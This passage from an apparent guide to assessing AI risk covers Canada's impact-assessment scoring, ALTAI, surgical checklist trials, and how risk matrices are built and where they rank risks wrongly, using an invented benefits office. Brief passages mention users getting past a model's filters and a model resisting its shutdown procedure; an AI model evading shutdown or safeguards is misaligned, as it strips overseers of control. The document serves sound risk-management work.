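Suppose the benefits office earns 58 mitigation points at the design stage. That is 75% of 77, so its current score stays at 90 and the project at Level III. Before launch, the office consults the charity and adds an audit trail, which brings it to 62 points, or just over 80%:

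90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 ≈ 45%

Four points for safeguards have moved the project to Level II, where it no longer needs the deputy head's approval or a person to make the final decision. The office could then plan to send letters without a caseworker's signature, although that change would require a new assessment. Any fixed deduction for safeguards can change the requirements this abruptly, regardless of what the safeguards achieve.

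One system that received a deduction is an AI assistant that helps with pay cases. The Government of Canada published its raw score of 54, mitigation score of 38 and current score of 46, which is 54 less 15%. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, so the 54 points are not directly comparable with the benefits office's 90. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the criteria and scoring have changed along with the questions, and that the Canadian team considers the tool a work in progress.

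### Severe harms and unknown answers

The benefits office received only one point for its decision. The question has eight categories to tick, including "other", and a maximum of eight points, which suggests that each category is worth one point. If so, the score for that area reflects how many fields a decision touches, and a system that handled only disability benefits would get one point out of eight, however much its users depended on the money.

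Adding the areas together can also hide a severe harm. Decision and impact are together worth 60 points, and data alone is worth 55. A system that scored full points for decision and impact and none elsewhere would reach 60 ÷ 169, or 36%. That is Level II, where the 2023 directive allows a decision with no person involved. Real systems with severe effects would probably score points in other areas too, because they tend to use sensitive personal data. But the total is still a sum of ranks, so a department cannot read it as an amount of harm.

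The rule for missing knowledge is harder to defend. The Secretariat tells teams that don't know the answer to a question to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for safeguards, because a team gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. But it can make the score for risks too low, most likely for the systems that a department understands least. Some questions, including the one about bias in the training data, have an "unsure" option with a box for an explanation. The question about effects on health and well-being doesn't, so a team with no idea would have to choose "little to no impact". If the benefits office lost six points this way, its raw score would be 84, or just under 50%, and the project would drop to Level II even with no safeguards.

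Outside experts could catch such answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to start by comparing the answers with the available evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. However, only Level I projects need no peer review, so answers that are too optimistic could place a project at that level without any outsider having to check them.

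The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model in employment insurance shows how much the required safeguards depend on a system's level. Under an older version of the tool, the model had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, with no deduction. That made it Level I, and the published form lists no requirement for peer review, notice to clients or analysis of how the system might affect different groups. The rating may well have been right, but the directive did not require an independent expert to confirm it.

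### Lists without a score

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), published in 2020 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, groups its questions under seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Organisations use it voluntarily to assess themselves. It does not combine the answers into a score that assigns the system a risk level, and the answers create no obligations.

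One of ALTAI's questions is whether the developers have procedures to keep users from relying too much on the system. For the benefits office, this question draws attention to the caseworkers who have stopped reading drafts. Because there is no score to lower, a team has less reason to play the problem down, but it also has less reason to act, since it could answer "no procedures yet" and still launch the system.

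*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a questionnaire on catastrophic risk that researchers complete about their own work. An "x-risk", or existential risk, is a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Researchers explain how their work is meant to reduce such risks and which hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes it directly affects. They also describe a future scenario in which it could prevent "the sudden, large-scale loss of life". Another part covers whether the work improves safety more than it improves AI's general capabilities, since a method that makes models safer may also make them more powerful.

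Completing this sheet is almost entirely a matter of judgement. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer settles whether research is relevant to existential risk. They include completed sheets for five papers, all of which they regard as reducing the risk. These examples help researchers learn to make the case for a project, but give them little practice in concluding that a project should stop. A reviewer would also struggle to refute an answer about a future catastrophe, whereas anyone with access to the benefits office's system can test which files the model opens.

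### What happened when surgeons used checklists

Neither Canada's tool nor ALTAI comes with a trial showing that it prevents harm. The evidence for checklists is much better in surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which a team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks that any antibiotics were given on time, and counts the instruments and sponges. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role.

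Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, compared results before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. The hospitals were in eight cities, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied a province that made surgical checklists compulsory, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted one with the three months after.

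| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65%, adjusted for differences between patients |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82%, adjusted in the same way |

In the eight hospitals, deaths fell by nearly half, more than chance would easily explain. The small fall in Ontario could have been due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The Ontario data are consistent with a modest benefit but, for practical purposes, rule out anything close to the halving in the earlier study.

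Ontario's hospitals may have improved less partly because their death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals. In the earlier study, the clearest improvement came at the poorer sites. Deaths at the four sites in richer countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could also have been chance. Neither study had a control group, so other improvements during the same months could have helped, and surgical teams may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were collecting data.

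How hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. The eight hospitals had local leaders, training and feedback on the steps that their teams were missing. Their teams carried out all six basic safety measures in 34% of operations before the checklist was introduced and in 57% afterwards. Ontario's hospitals had to report their use of the checklist publicly and said that they used it in nearly every operation, but a hospital could report using it even if nobody had stopped to listen. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation for the study's result was that teams had not really been using the checklist.

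A later trial offers some evidence in the checklist's favour. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell overall, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. Together, these studies suggest that a checklist can help when teams take it up properly, and that ordering teams to use it may achieve little.

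The size of the surgical benefit doesn't carry over to AI. Surgeons repeat similar operations thousands of times, many items on their checklist have a known connection to infection or injury, and a hospital can count deaths within 30 days. An AI team may complete a questionnaire only twice in the life of a project, and a person whose claim is wrongly refused may never learn of the error. The warning about records does apply to AI. Ontario hospitals reported completing the checklist almost every time, yet survival did not clearly improve, so a full set of completed AI assessments would be weak evidence that anybody was safer.

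Governments could run a version of the Norwegian trial. Canada, for instance, could introduce new questions department by department in random order and count the faults reviewers find before launch. This would show whether the questions changed what ordinary teams noticed, though it would not measure catastrophic risk.

### Checklists in the hands of AI teams

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design an AI fairness checklist. The practitioners said fairness work depended on a few committed individuals, who often had no official time for it. They thought a checklist could support those people, for example by making it normal to raise a concern before launch. But they feared that colleagues would ignore or misuse a list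 that didn't fit the way they already worked, or would treat fairness as just ticking off technical steps.

The resulting list covers a product from first idea to operation after launch, and for many items, teams discuss a problem instead of certifying that it is solved. Madaio and colleagues studied what practitioners wanted but did not measure whether products became fairer, so their work is evidence about how to design a checklist but not about whether it works.

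Fitting questions to real work is still a problem. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, issued a checklist in May 2026 on human intervention in automated decisions. EDPS (2026) stresses that oversight depends on how an organisation designs it and carries it out, and that risky processing needs more formal and robust arrangements. The benefits office could truthfully tick "a human reviews every letter", but it would learn more about its oversight by recording how many letters each caseworker signs in an hour and what share of planted mistakes they catch.

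No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared harm with and without an AI checklist. The IBM interviews provide indirect evidence on coverage, because a checklist based on the AI Risk Atlas would probably share the gaps they revealed.

### Box-ticking and risks that nobody has listed

People who dismiss checklists as box-ticking usually mean that staff fill them in just to finish them, and that managers then treat the completed form as proof of safety. A scored questionnaire also gives staff a motive to understate risks, since a lower level means fewer duties. In *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early Research Money article about the Canadian tool, the communication scholar Fenwick McKelvey noted criticism that the tool's format might make it less effective for evaluation and that its score left room for interpretation. The article cites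 a newspaper report that the only assessment submitted by then came from the Treasury Board itself.

One remedy is to require explanations. In June 2025, the Canadian government added more detailed questions and more space to describe impacts and safeguards. A team that says its training data contain no biases now has to explain how it confirmed this, which is harder to fake than a ticked box and gives a reviewer something to question. This protects less than it once would have, because a language model can write a plausible explanation in seconds, so a reviewer needs to ask for the test results behind it.

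Independent review helps if the reviewer has the time, access and freedom to disagree. Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months and recommends reviewers from outside the department, normally with at least five years' relevant experience. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest. But the department chooses them, may pay them, and can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. Reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's outputs, so they may be judging documents that the project team wrote.

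Someone must also be able to stop the project. In Canada, the review and the department's response go to the responsible assistant deputy minister before launch, and the most consequential systems need approval from higher up. But no score rules a system out, since the Treasury Board could approve even a project with the maximum 169 points. During its fourth review, the Secretariat proposed defining some uses as unacceptable, such as police acting against someone solely because an AI system had predicted a crime. Such a ban works better as a separate yes-or-no question than as points in a total, because good answers to other questions can't offset it.

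None of these remedies fully deals with harms that no one has thought of. A fixed list covers only what its writers knew at the time, and a team that has answered every question may stop looking. Open questions can widen the search, particularly if people outside the team answer them. The consultation section of Canada's questionnaire lists clients, unions and Indigenous organisations among the possible partners. An organisation can also add questions as it learns. Under amendments that the Canadian government proposed in 2024, departments would document complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule the system, and use these records to correct problems. The records could also suggest questions for the next edition, but only about harms that had already occurred.

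Even without knowing what will go wrong, the benefits office can ask who is allowed to switch the model off on a Friday evening, how that person would learn of a problem, and whether the caseworkers could still send the letters on Monday.

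## How a risk matrix is built and read

After drawing bow-tie diagrams and completing checklists, a team may have identified twenty risks but have only enough money to deal with five of them this year. A risk matrix helps the team choose, because each risk's cell in the grid shows its priority.

### A grid from the US military

Engineers in the US armed forces did much to establish the method. *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), an early edition of their standard on system safety, assessed the severity and probability of a hazard separately. The 1984 edition had a grid with five levels of probability and four of severity, as does the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E. The page *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* on AcqNotes, a web guide to defence purchasing, lists a September 2023 change to the 2012 edition.

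| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost at least $10 million. Occasional means the accident is likely to happen at some time during the life of one item, such as a truck. If an engineer expected a brake fault to kill someone at some time during the truck's life, the fault would be Catastrophic and Occasional, which gives a risk rating of High. Under the standard, representative data are preferable to verbal descriptions of likelihood when engineers have such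 data. Its example scale puts Occasional between one in 1,000 and one in 100.

A sixth level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists. Training, warnings and protective equipment are never enough to justify it. So the benefits office could not eliminate leaks of a hidden address by training its caseworkers, but it could eliminate leaks through the model by never giving the model the address.

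The priority also affects who must agree to a risk. A separate department instruction names the officials who must accept each risk before the system exposes anyone to it. A user representative must agree before an official accepts a Serious or High risk.

IEC/ISO 31010, the standard on assessment techniques, describes the risk matrix for a much wider range of organisations and calls it a consequence/likelihood matrix. Koessler and Schuett follow the 2019 edition when they explain how to build one. An organisation defines a severity scale and a likelihood scale, usually with three to five steps each. It then assigns a priority to every combination, and it can attach a decision rule to each priority.

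### Building the office's matrix

In the invented example, the benefits office starts with the severity scale. Suppose it sends 30,000 letters a year and a wrong letter can cost a claimant up to a month's benefit. The scale has to cover lost money and other kinds of harm.

| Severity | Lost money | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | A claimant gets a confusing letter, which the office corrects the same day |
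| Minor | Payments arrive up to a week late | A claimant has to make an extra visit to the office |
| Moderate | Fewer than 1,000 claimants lose a month's benefit | A stranger sees a claimant's name and case number |
| Major | 1,000 to 9,999 claimants lose a month's benefit | Someone misuses a claimant's identity |
| Catastrophic | 10,000 or more claimants lose a month's benefit | A claimant dies or suffers a permanent injury |

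According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis must span every outcome people consider possible for the system. The office therefore needs a category for death, even if nobody there expects a letter to cause one.

The likelihood categories need a stated time period and exposure. The office uses the chance that an event happens at least once in 12 months, anywhere in the office. An event with a 4% chance each year has an 18% chance of happening within five years (1 − 0.96⁵), if the years are independent. If 50 cities ran the same assistant, each with an independent 4% chance, the event would have an 87% chance of happening in at least one of them within a year (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). The Department of Defense therefore defines each level twice, for a single item and for the whole fleet. For example, the army can reasonably expect an accident rated Remote to happen to some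 truck in its fleet, even though it is unlikely in the life of any one truck.

The office then gives each cell one of four priorities and decides what each priority requires:

| Priority | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| Low | The risk's owner accepts it and reviews it once a year |
| Medium | The head of casework may accept it after considering further safeguards |
| High | The director must accept it in writing and set a date for further safeguards |
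| Very high | The affected function stays off until new safeguards lower the priority |

Without these rules, the matrix would only sort the risks. The office has to write the rules, like any criteria for accepting risk, before it rates anything.

### Four risks on one grid

The completed matrix has the four risks in place. Each rating takes account of the safeguards that the office already has.

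| Likelihood in 12 months | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (over 90%) | Low | Medium | High: **wrong advice** | Very high | Very high |
| Likely (over 50%, up to 90%) | Low | Medium | High | Very high: **unchecked drafts** | Very high |
| Possible (10% to 50%) | Low | Low | Medium: **unequal errors** | High: **data leak** | Very high |
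| Unlikely (1% to under 10%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (under 1%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |

The office records a reason for each half of each rating:

| Risk | Why this likelihood | Why this severity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | About one letter in 100 already reaches a claimant with an error | That makes about 300 wrong letters a year, and the office can repay the money |
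| Unequal errors | The supplier found no gap in five languages, but nobody has tested Somali | Fewer than 1,000 claimants would lose money |
| Data leak | The team puts each of the three causes on its bow tie at about 4% a year | A thief could use the data to pose as the claimant |
| Unchecked drafts | Caseworkers catch fewer planted mistakes every month | If four letters in 100 went out wrong, as in the earlier example, about 1,200 claimants a year could lose money |

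Under its own rules, the office has to stop using the model to draft letters until it has dealt with the risk of unchecked drafts, for instance by capping the number of letters each caseworker signs in a day. The director has to sign off on the risks of wrong advice and of the leak. The head of casework may accept the risk of unequal errors, but its rating is the least reliable of the four, because the office chose "possible" without anyone having looked. A test on a few hundred Somali cases could move that risk up or down by two rows.

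The ratings also overlap because unchecked drafts are one cause of wrong advice. The office has therefore counted some letters twice, and anyone who treated the two entries as separate harms would overestimate the total.

### Choices behind the colours

Organisations usually colour the cells of a risk matrix from green to red. The colours make the matrix look like a measurement, but an organisation could get different colours from the same facts.

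How finely the risks are split can change their ratings. If each of the three causes independently has a 4% chance of producing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. That makes a leak "Possible" and its rating High. If the head of IT entered the three causes separately, each would be "Unlikely" and rated Medium, and the director would no longer have to sign for any of them. Koessler and Schuett advise organisations to describe all their risks at a similar level of detail, because otherwise they can't be validly compared. This makes the entries comparable but doesn't determine which level of detail is right.

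Risks also need to be split by consequence, because a rating's likelihood and severity must describe the same outcome. *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) gives the example of a wet kitchen floor, where a bruise, a serious injury and a death are separate risks with very different likelihoods. The worst result of a leak at the benefits office is that a violent former partner finds and kills a claimant. If the office paired that death with the 11.5% chance of any leak, it would rate the risk Very high. But only a small fraction of leaks would reach such a person, so the office should enter this outcome separately as Rare and Catastrophic, which gives a rating of High.

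Someone also has to decide which harms are equally bad. The Department of Defense puts one death in the same category as a loss of $10 million, and the office has put one in the same category as 10,000 missed payments. The UK Ministry of Defence says one matrix can cover different kinds of loss if assessors can express them in common terms, such as money, but someone still has to choose a price for each kind. The office's severity table has no entry for unfairness, so unequal errors affect the rating only through the money people lose. If the office added "one language group gets persistently worse service" to the Major row, the risk would move from Medium to High.

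The layout of the priorities can favour severity or likelihood. Koessler and Schuett reproduce an example matrix from IEC/ISO 31010 that gives likelihood more weight, but they suggest that companies could do the opposite for catastrophic risks from AI, because the likelihoods are so uncertain. The office's matrix also favours severity. It ranks an event that is Possible and Catastrophic above one that is Almost certain and Moderate, although each has one rating at the top of its scale and one in the middle. A matrix that favoured likelihood would reverse that order and raise wrong advice to Very high. The choice of layout depends on how much frequent, repairable harm the city would accept to avoid a rare disaster, so more data on letters could not settle it.

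### Severity categories for AI

The military categories cover injuries, damaged equipment and pollution, but not the harm a model causes by persuading someone to join a violent movement. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapts them for general-purpose models. Its second-highest category, Critical, includes manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm, as well as errors with serious consequences for many people. The top category includes "direct harm", which could cover almost any injury. Khlaaf also removed the dollar thresholds, so assessors must decide what counts as a "significant" or "moderate" loss.

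Khlaaf's grid crosses these categories with the five military levels of probability, but its cells contain only codes such as 1A or 4E. Her sample entry is a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers in patients with darker skin, whom its training data do not properly represent. She rates this risk 2B (Critical and Probable). The military grid would rank 2B as High, but Khlaaf's grid assigns it no priority, so a company that adopted her grid would still have to write the priorities and decision rules. Khlaaf also gives no method for arriving at the B, because she leaves the estimation of likelihood outside the paper's scope and calls it an open problem.

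Khlaaf's insistence on rating a model in a particular use is more useful to an organisation like the benefits office. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess at once, so she asks assessors to define the setting first, including the field, the users and the people the system affects. The same wrong answer about a deadline could be Minor in a library's chatbot and Moderate at the benefits office.

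If the top severity category starts at one death, a fatal accident and a pandemic get the same rating. Koessler and Schuett therefore suggest adding a "global" category above "catastrophic", so that an AI company could put a leaked trade secret, a fatal accident and an engineered pandemic on one matrix and still rate the last two differently. The new category still covers an enormous range, and they concede that comparing the ultimate outcomes is very hard. A company would have to weigh 100 million deaths against, for example, lasting damage to a society's ability to tell true from false.

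One suggestion is that companies rate the sources of a catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself. A terrorist attack with a new pathogen could become several entries in the matrix, one for each way users might get past a model's safeguards. A company can test whether users get past a filter, so it has more evidence for these ratings. But getting past a filter does no harm by itself, so to rate its severity someone still has to judge how much more likely it makes the attack.

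### When nobody can estimate likelihood

The Department of Defense had already met this problem with ordinary software. Its standard says that the probability that a single software function will fail is difficult to determine and cannot come from historical data. It therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the program has over the hardware. The scale runs from programs that act with no chance for anyone to intervene safely, through those that leave time to intervene, to those with no influence on safety. This gives a second grid, whose cells determine how much analysis and testing engineers must do. For a program that acts alone and could kill someone, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. The standard warns that this grid looks like a risk matrix but does not assess risk.

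By analogy, the benefits office could ask how much control the model has over the office's letters. While caseworkers check the drafts, the model only supplies information and the caseworkers decide. If they start signing the drafts without reading them, the model effectively decides alone, and the office should test it accordingly. The office can see that change without knowing how often the model errs.

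Koessler and Schuett propose another substitute for probability: vulnerability, a weakness that leaves a system open to harm. Assessors rate it high, medium or low, mainly by whether safeguards exist and work. They can also consider whether the threat comes from inside or outside, whether it is deliberate, and how fast the harm would develop. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, similarly uses the effectiveness of safeguards in place of probability for military projects.

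For the leaked address, the office can't estimate how many violent former partners will try to trick the model, but it can find out today whether the model opens other people's files. If the model doesn't, the office might rate its own vulnerability as medium, because prevention is good but, as the bow tie showed, there is almost no remedy. The office can check both prevention and remedy, so the rating doesn't depend on a guess about attackers.

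A vulnerability rating, however, leaves out how often the threat arises. Two offices with identical safeguards would get the same rating even if attackers targeted one every day and never targeted the other. Vulnerability ratings also can't share a grid with likelihood ratings, because "high" means different things on the two scales. And for the risks whose likelihood is hardest to estimate, such as loss of control, there is also little evidence on safeguards. If a company doesn't know whether its shutdown procedure would work against an uncooperative model, its vulnerability rating is also a guess.

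### A score from 1 to 64

Some organisations multiply several ranks instead of reading a priority from a grid. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the chip company NVIDIA scores the hazards of its AI models:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Part of the formula | Ranks |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
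| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Scores range from 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 to 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. The first bracket adds duration and speed of onset to represent severity. The second represents how well people can observe the hazard, which an ordinary matrix omits. Including observability would help the benefits office, where the problem with unchecked drafts is that nobody notices them.

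The severity bracket omits two important factors, how many people a hazard hurts and how badly. Suppose the office rates leaks as low-frequency, permanent, instantaneous, hard to detect and random. The score is 2 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 24, whether the stranger learns a claimant's bus-pass number or the address of someone in hiding.

The formula shows how separate safeguards are supposed to reduce a risk. In NVIDIA's template, a disinformation hazard starts at 49 and falls to 5 after the developers block toxic prompts, limit how fast users can send requests and add a hidden watermark. The published ranks can't produce 49, since the possible scores jump from 48 to 64. But a hazard could start at 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48. If blocking prompts cut the frequency to very low, the request limit made the onset gradual and the watermark moved detectability from "latent" to "hard to detect", the score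 would fall to 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5. Each of those changes needs evidence, and the arithmetic treats ranks as if they were amounts. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact figure for a single risk offers little insight and that comparing models and types of risk matters more.

NVIDIA bases its approval rules on a different rating, from MR1 to MR5. It ranks each model on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ranks sets the level. A frontier model would be MR5 and need approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. Restricting a model's use can lower its level, but ordinary safeguards can't. Taking the highest rank is cruder than multiplying the ranks, but it prevents a low rank for autonomy from offsetting a high one for capabilities. Few companies in this field have clear rules about how much risk they will accept.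 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks and gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

### Why people keep using matrices

Talbot, a risk practitioner who promotes his own risk-assessment software, accepts most of the technical criticisms of matrices but still defends using them to inform decisions, as long as they don't replace judgment. A group can rate its main risks in one workshop, and the result fits on a page that a busy director will read. He argues that any risk in the top ten needs attention, and that it rarely matters whether it ranks third or fourth.

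In his hypothetical case, assessors first rate a minor injury from a slip on the kitchen floor as unlikely. They then check the incident reports and find that it has happened more than seven times in ten years. They also realise that an internal committee would look into it. The risk moves from Very low to Low, which hardly affects its rank. But repairing the leaking pipe would cost very little, so the organisation should do it whatever the colour of the cell.

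The second argument for a matrix is that it shows different kinds of risk together. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices to AI companies partly for this reason, since a company could compare catastrophic risks with threats to its finances or reputation. A board that sees financial risks every month but catastrophic risks only once a year will probably neglect the catastrophic ones. However, the comparison depends on judgements about which harms are equally severe, so the board should see the severity table along with the coloured grid.

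Talbot thinks the discussion can be worth more than the rating. For it to be useful, he says, the group must define the risk precisely, including what is at stake, who or what might cause the harm, what would happen and what the result would be. For example, "compromise of sensitive information" could mean a spy, a stolen briefcase or an email to the wrong address. He expects independent teams to reach similar ratings if the risks are precise and the scales are well defined, but he offers no data to support this.

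At the benefits office, the head of IT might rate a leak Rare because the model can open only one claimant's file, while a caseworker might rate it Likely because she has twice caught herself pasting the wrong person's details into a letter. Each is right about the part of the work they know. Having to choose one row makes them explain their ratings, so the office learns about the pasting errors before a claimant does. A group could find this out without a matrix, but people who only have to agree that leaks are "a concern" can do so without giving their reasons.

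## Where risk matrices rank risks wrongly

Even after a good discussion, a group using a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the benefits office adds two risks to its matrix. A faulty letter template will almost certainly cost about ten claimants a month's benefit this year. This counts as Almost certain and Moderate, so its priority is High. A misread rule has a 9% chance of costing 9,000 claimants a month's benefit. This counts as Unlikely and Major, so its priority is Medium. On average, the template would cost about 10 claimants a year a month's benefit, and the misread rule would cost 810 claimants the same amount (9% of 9,000). But the director has to sign for the template risk, while the head of casework can accept the misread rule risk.

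Nobody at the office has misjudged anything. The error comes from the grid, where "Moderate" covers any loss from one claimant to 999 and every risk in a cell gets the same priority. The best-known analysis of such errors is by Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

### What a grid can tell apart

Cox compared a matrix's ratings with the quantity they are supposed to represent, which he took to be probability multiplied by severity. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. He called this "poor resolution". It occurs partly because a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which is known as "range compression".

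According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the axes of a risk matrix are usually logarithmic, with each band ten times the one below. The largest risk in a cell can therefore be ten times as likely and ten times as severe as the smallest, which makes it 100 times as large, even though both get the same rating. One colour usually covers several cells, so risks of the same colour can differ even more.

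### Cox's three conditions

Cox then asked which colourings are defensible. The blog Eight to Late explains his answer step by step in *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*. Both axes run from 0 to 1, green is the lowest priority and red the highest, and the colouring has to meet three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
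- **Betweenness:** a risk that grows in both probability and severity can't go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because the lines that join equal risks are curves and the edges of cells are straight. Cox therefore applies the condition only to red and green.

Weak consistency alone means that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose they met at a probability of 0.5, with red above. A green risk just below the edge could have a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 0.99, for a product of about 0.49. That is larger than the product of about 0.39 for a red risk just above the edge with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.76. Red also can't appear in the bottom row or the left column, because every cell there contains risks close to zero. A matrix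 that meets the condition therefore needs at least three colours.

With all three conditions in force, the whole bottom row and left column must be green, and the next row and column can't contain any red. A 3×3 or 4×4 matrix with three colours then has only one possible pattern. This is the 4×4 version:

| Probability | Severity 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
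| 0.75 to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to 0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Even here, the ranking of two risks is only guaranteed to be correct if one is red and the other is green. A yellow risk can be larger than a red one, and the matrix doesn't rank risks of the same colour against each other. If risks fall evenly across the grid, red-green pairs make up 2 × 7/16 × 4/16, or about 22%, of all random pairs, compared with about 12% in the 3×3 version.

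The benefits office's matrix meets the first condition, at least for money. Every Very high risk would cost at least 500 claimants a month's benefit on average, and every Low risk fewer than ten. The matrix ranks the template and the misread rule in the wrong order, which Cox's conditions allow because both risks are in the middle. But it breaks the rule about the bottom row by rating a Rare and Catastrophic risk High. Cox's rule would make that cell green, which is awkward for anyone who worries mainly about an unlikely catastrophe.

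### When the order is upside down

Cox's most damaging example uses a 2×2 grid in which both axes change from low to high at 0.5. A risk that is low on both axes is rated Low, and a risk that is high on only one is rated Medium. If probability and severity always add up to 0.75, likelier risks are milder and no risk can be high on both axes.

Suppose each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75, and its size is their product. A Medium risk has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its size is below 0.125. A Low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its size is between 0.125 and about 0.14. Every Low risk is therefore at least as large as every Medium one. For example, a risk with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is Medium, with a size of 0.035, while one with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is Low, with a size of 0.14.

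Anyone who used this matrix to choose between a Medium and a Low risk would choose wrongly every time, whereas they would be right half the time by flipping a coin. This is why Cox says matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning one tends to fall as the other rises.

In many sets of risks, the more severe events are rarer. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out that organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events, which makes those events rarer. AI risks probably follow the same pattern, since wrong answers are common and a catastrophic loss of control has never happened.

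To find out how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues used a risk matrix to rate 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, based on Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so Cox's condition held. The risks rated low differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix ranked all of them correctly relative to the medium ones. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their calculated risk was smaller than that of a common virus it rated low.

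The study suggests that Cox's example is an extreme case of a real weakness. But the test was small, and the researchers had to choose the severity numbers themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV, so the "true" risks they checked the matrix against were partly their own judgements.

Cox also found that an earlier edition of the US military standard could rank two risks in the wrong order, an example retold in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021). One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small spill counts as negligible in severity and is rated a medium risk, while the large one is rated high. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. The ranking is wrong because the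 assessors rated single spills. Rating each machine's weekly total would have put the two in the right order.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel looked for such flaws in published matrices. According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best* (2014), they searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. Of these, 68 dated from 2000 or later, recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. After they removed repeated examples, 30 were left, most of which did not assign their colours in a logically consistent way.

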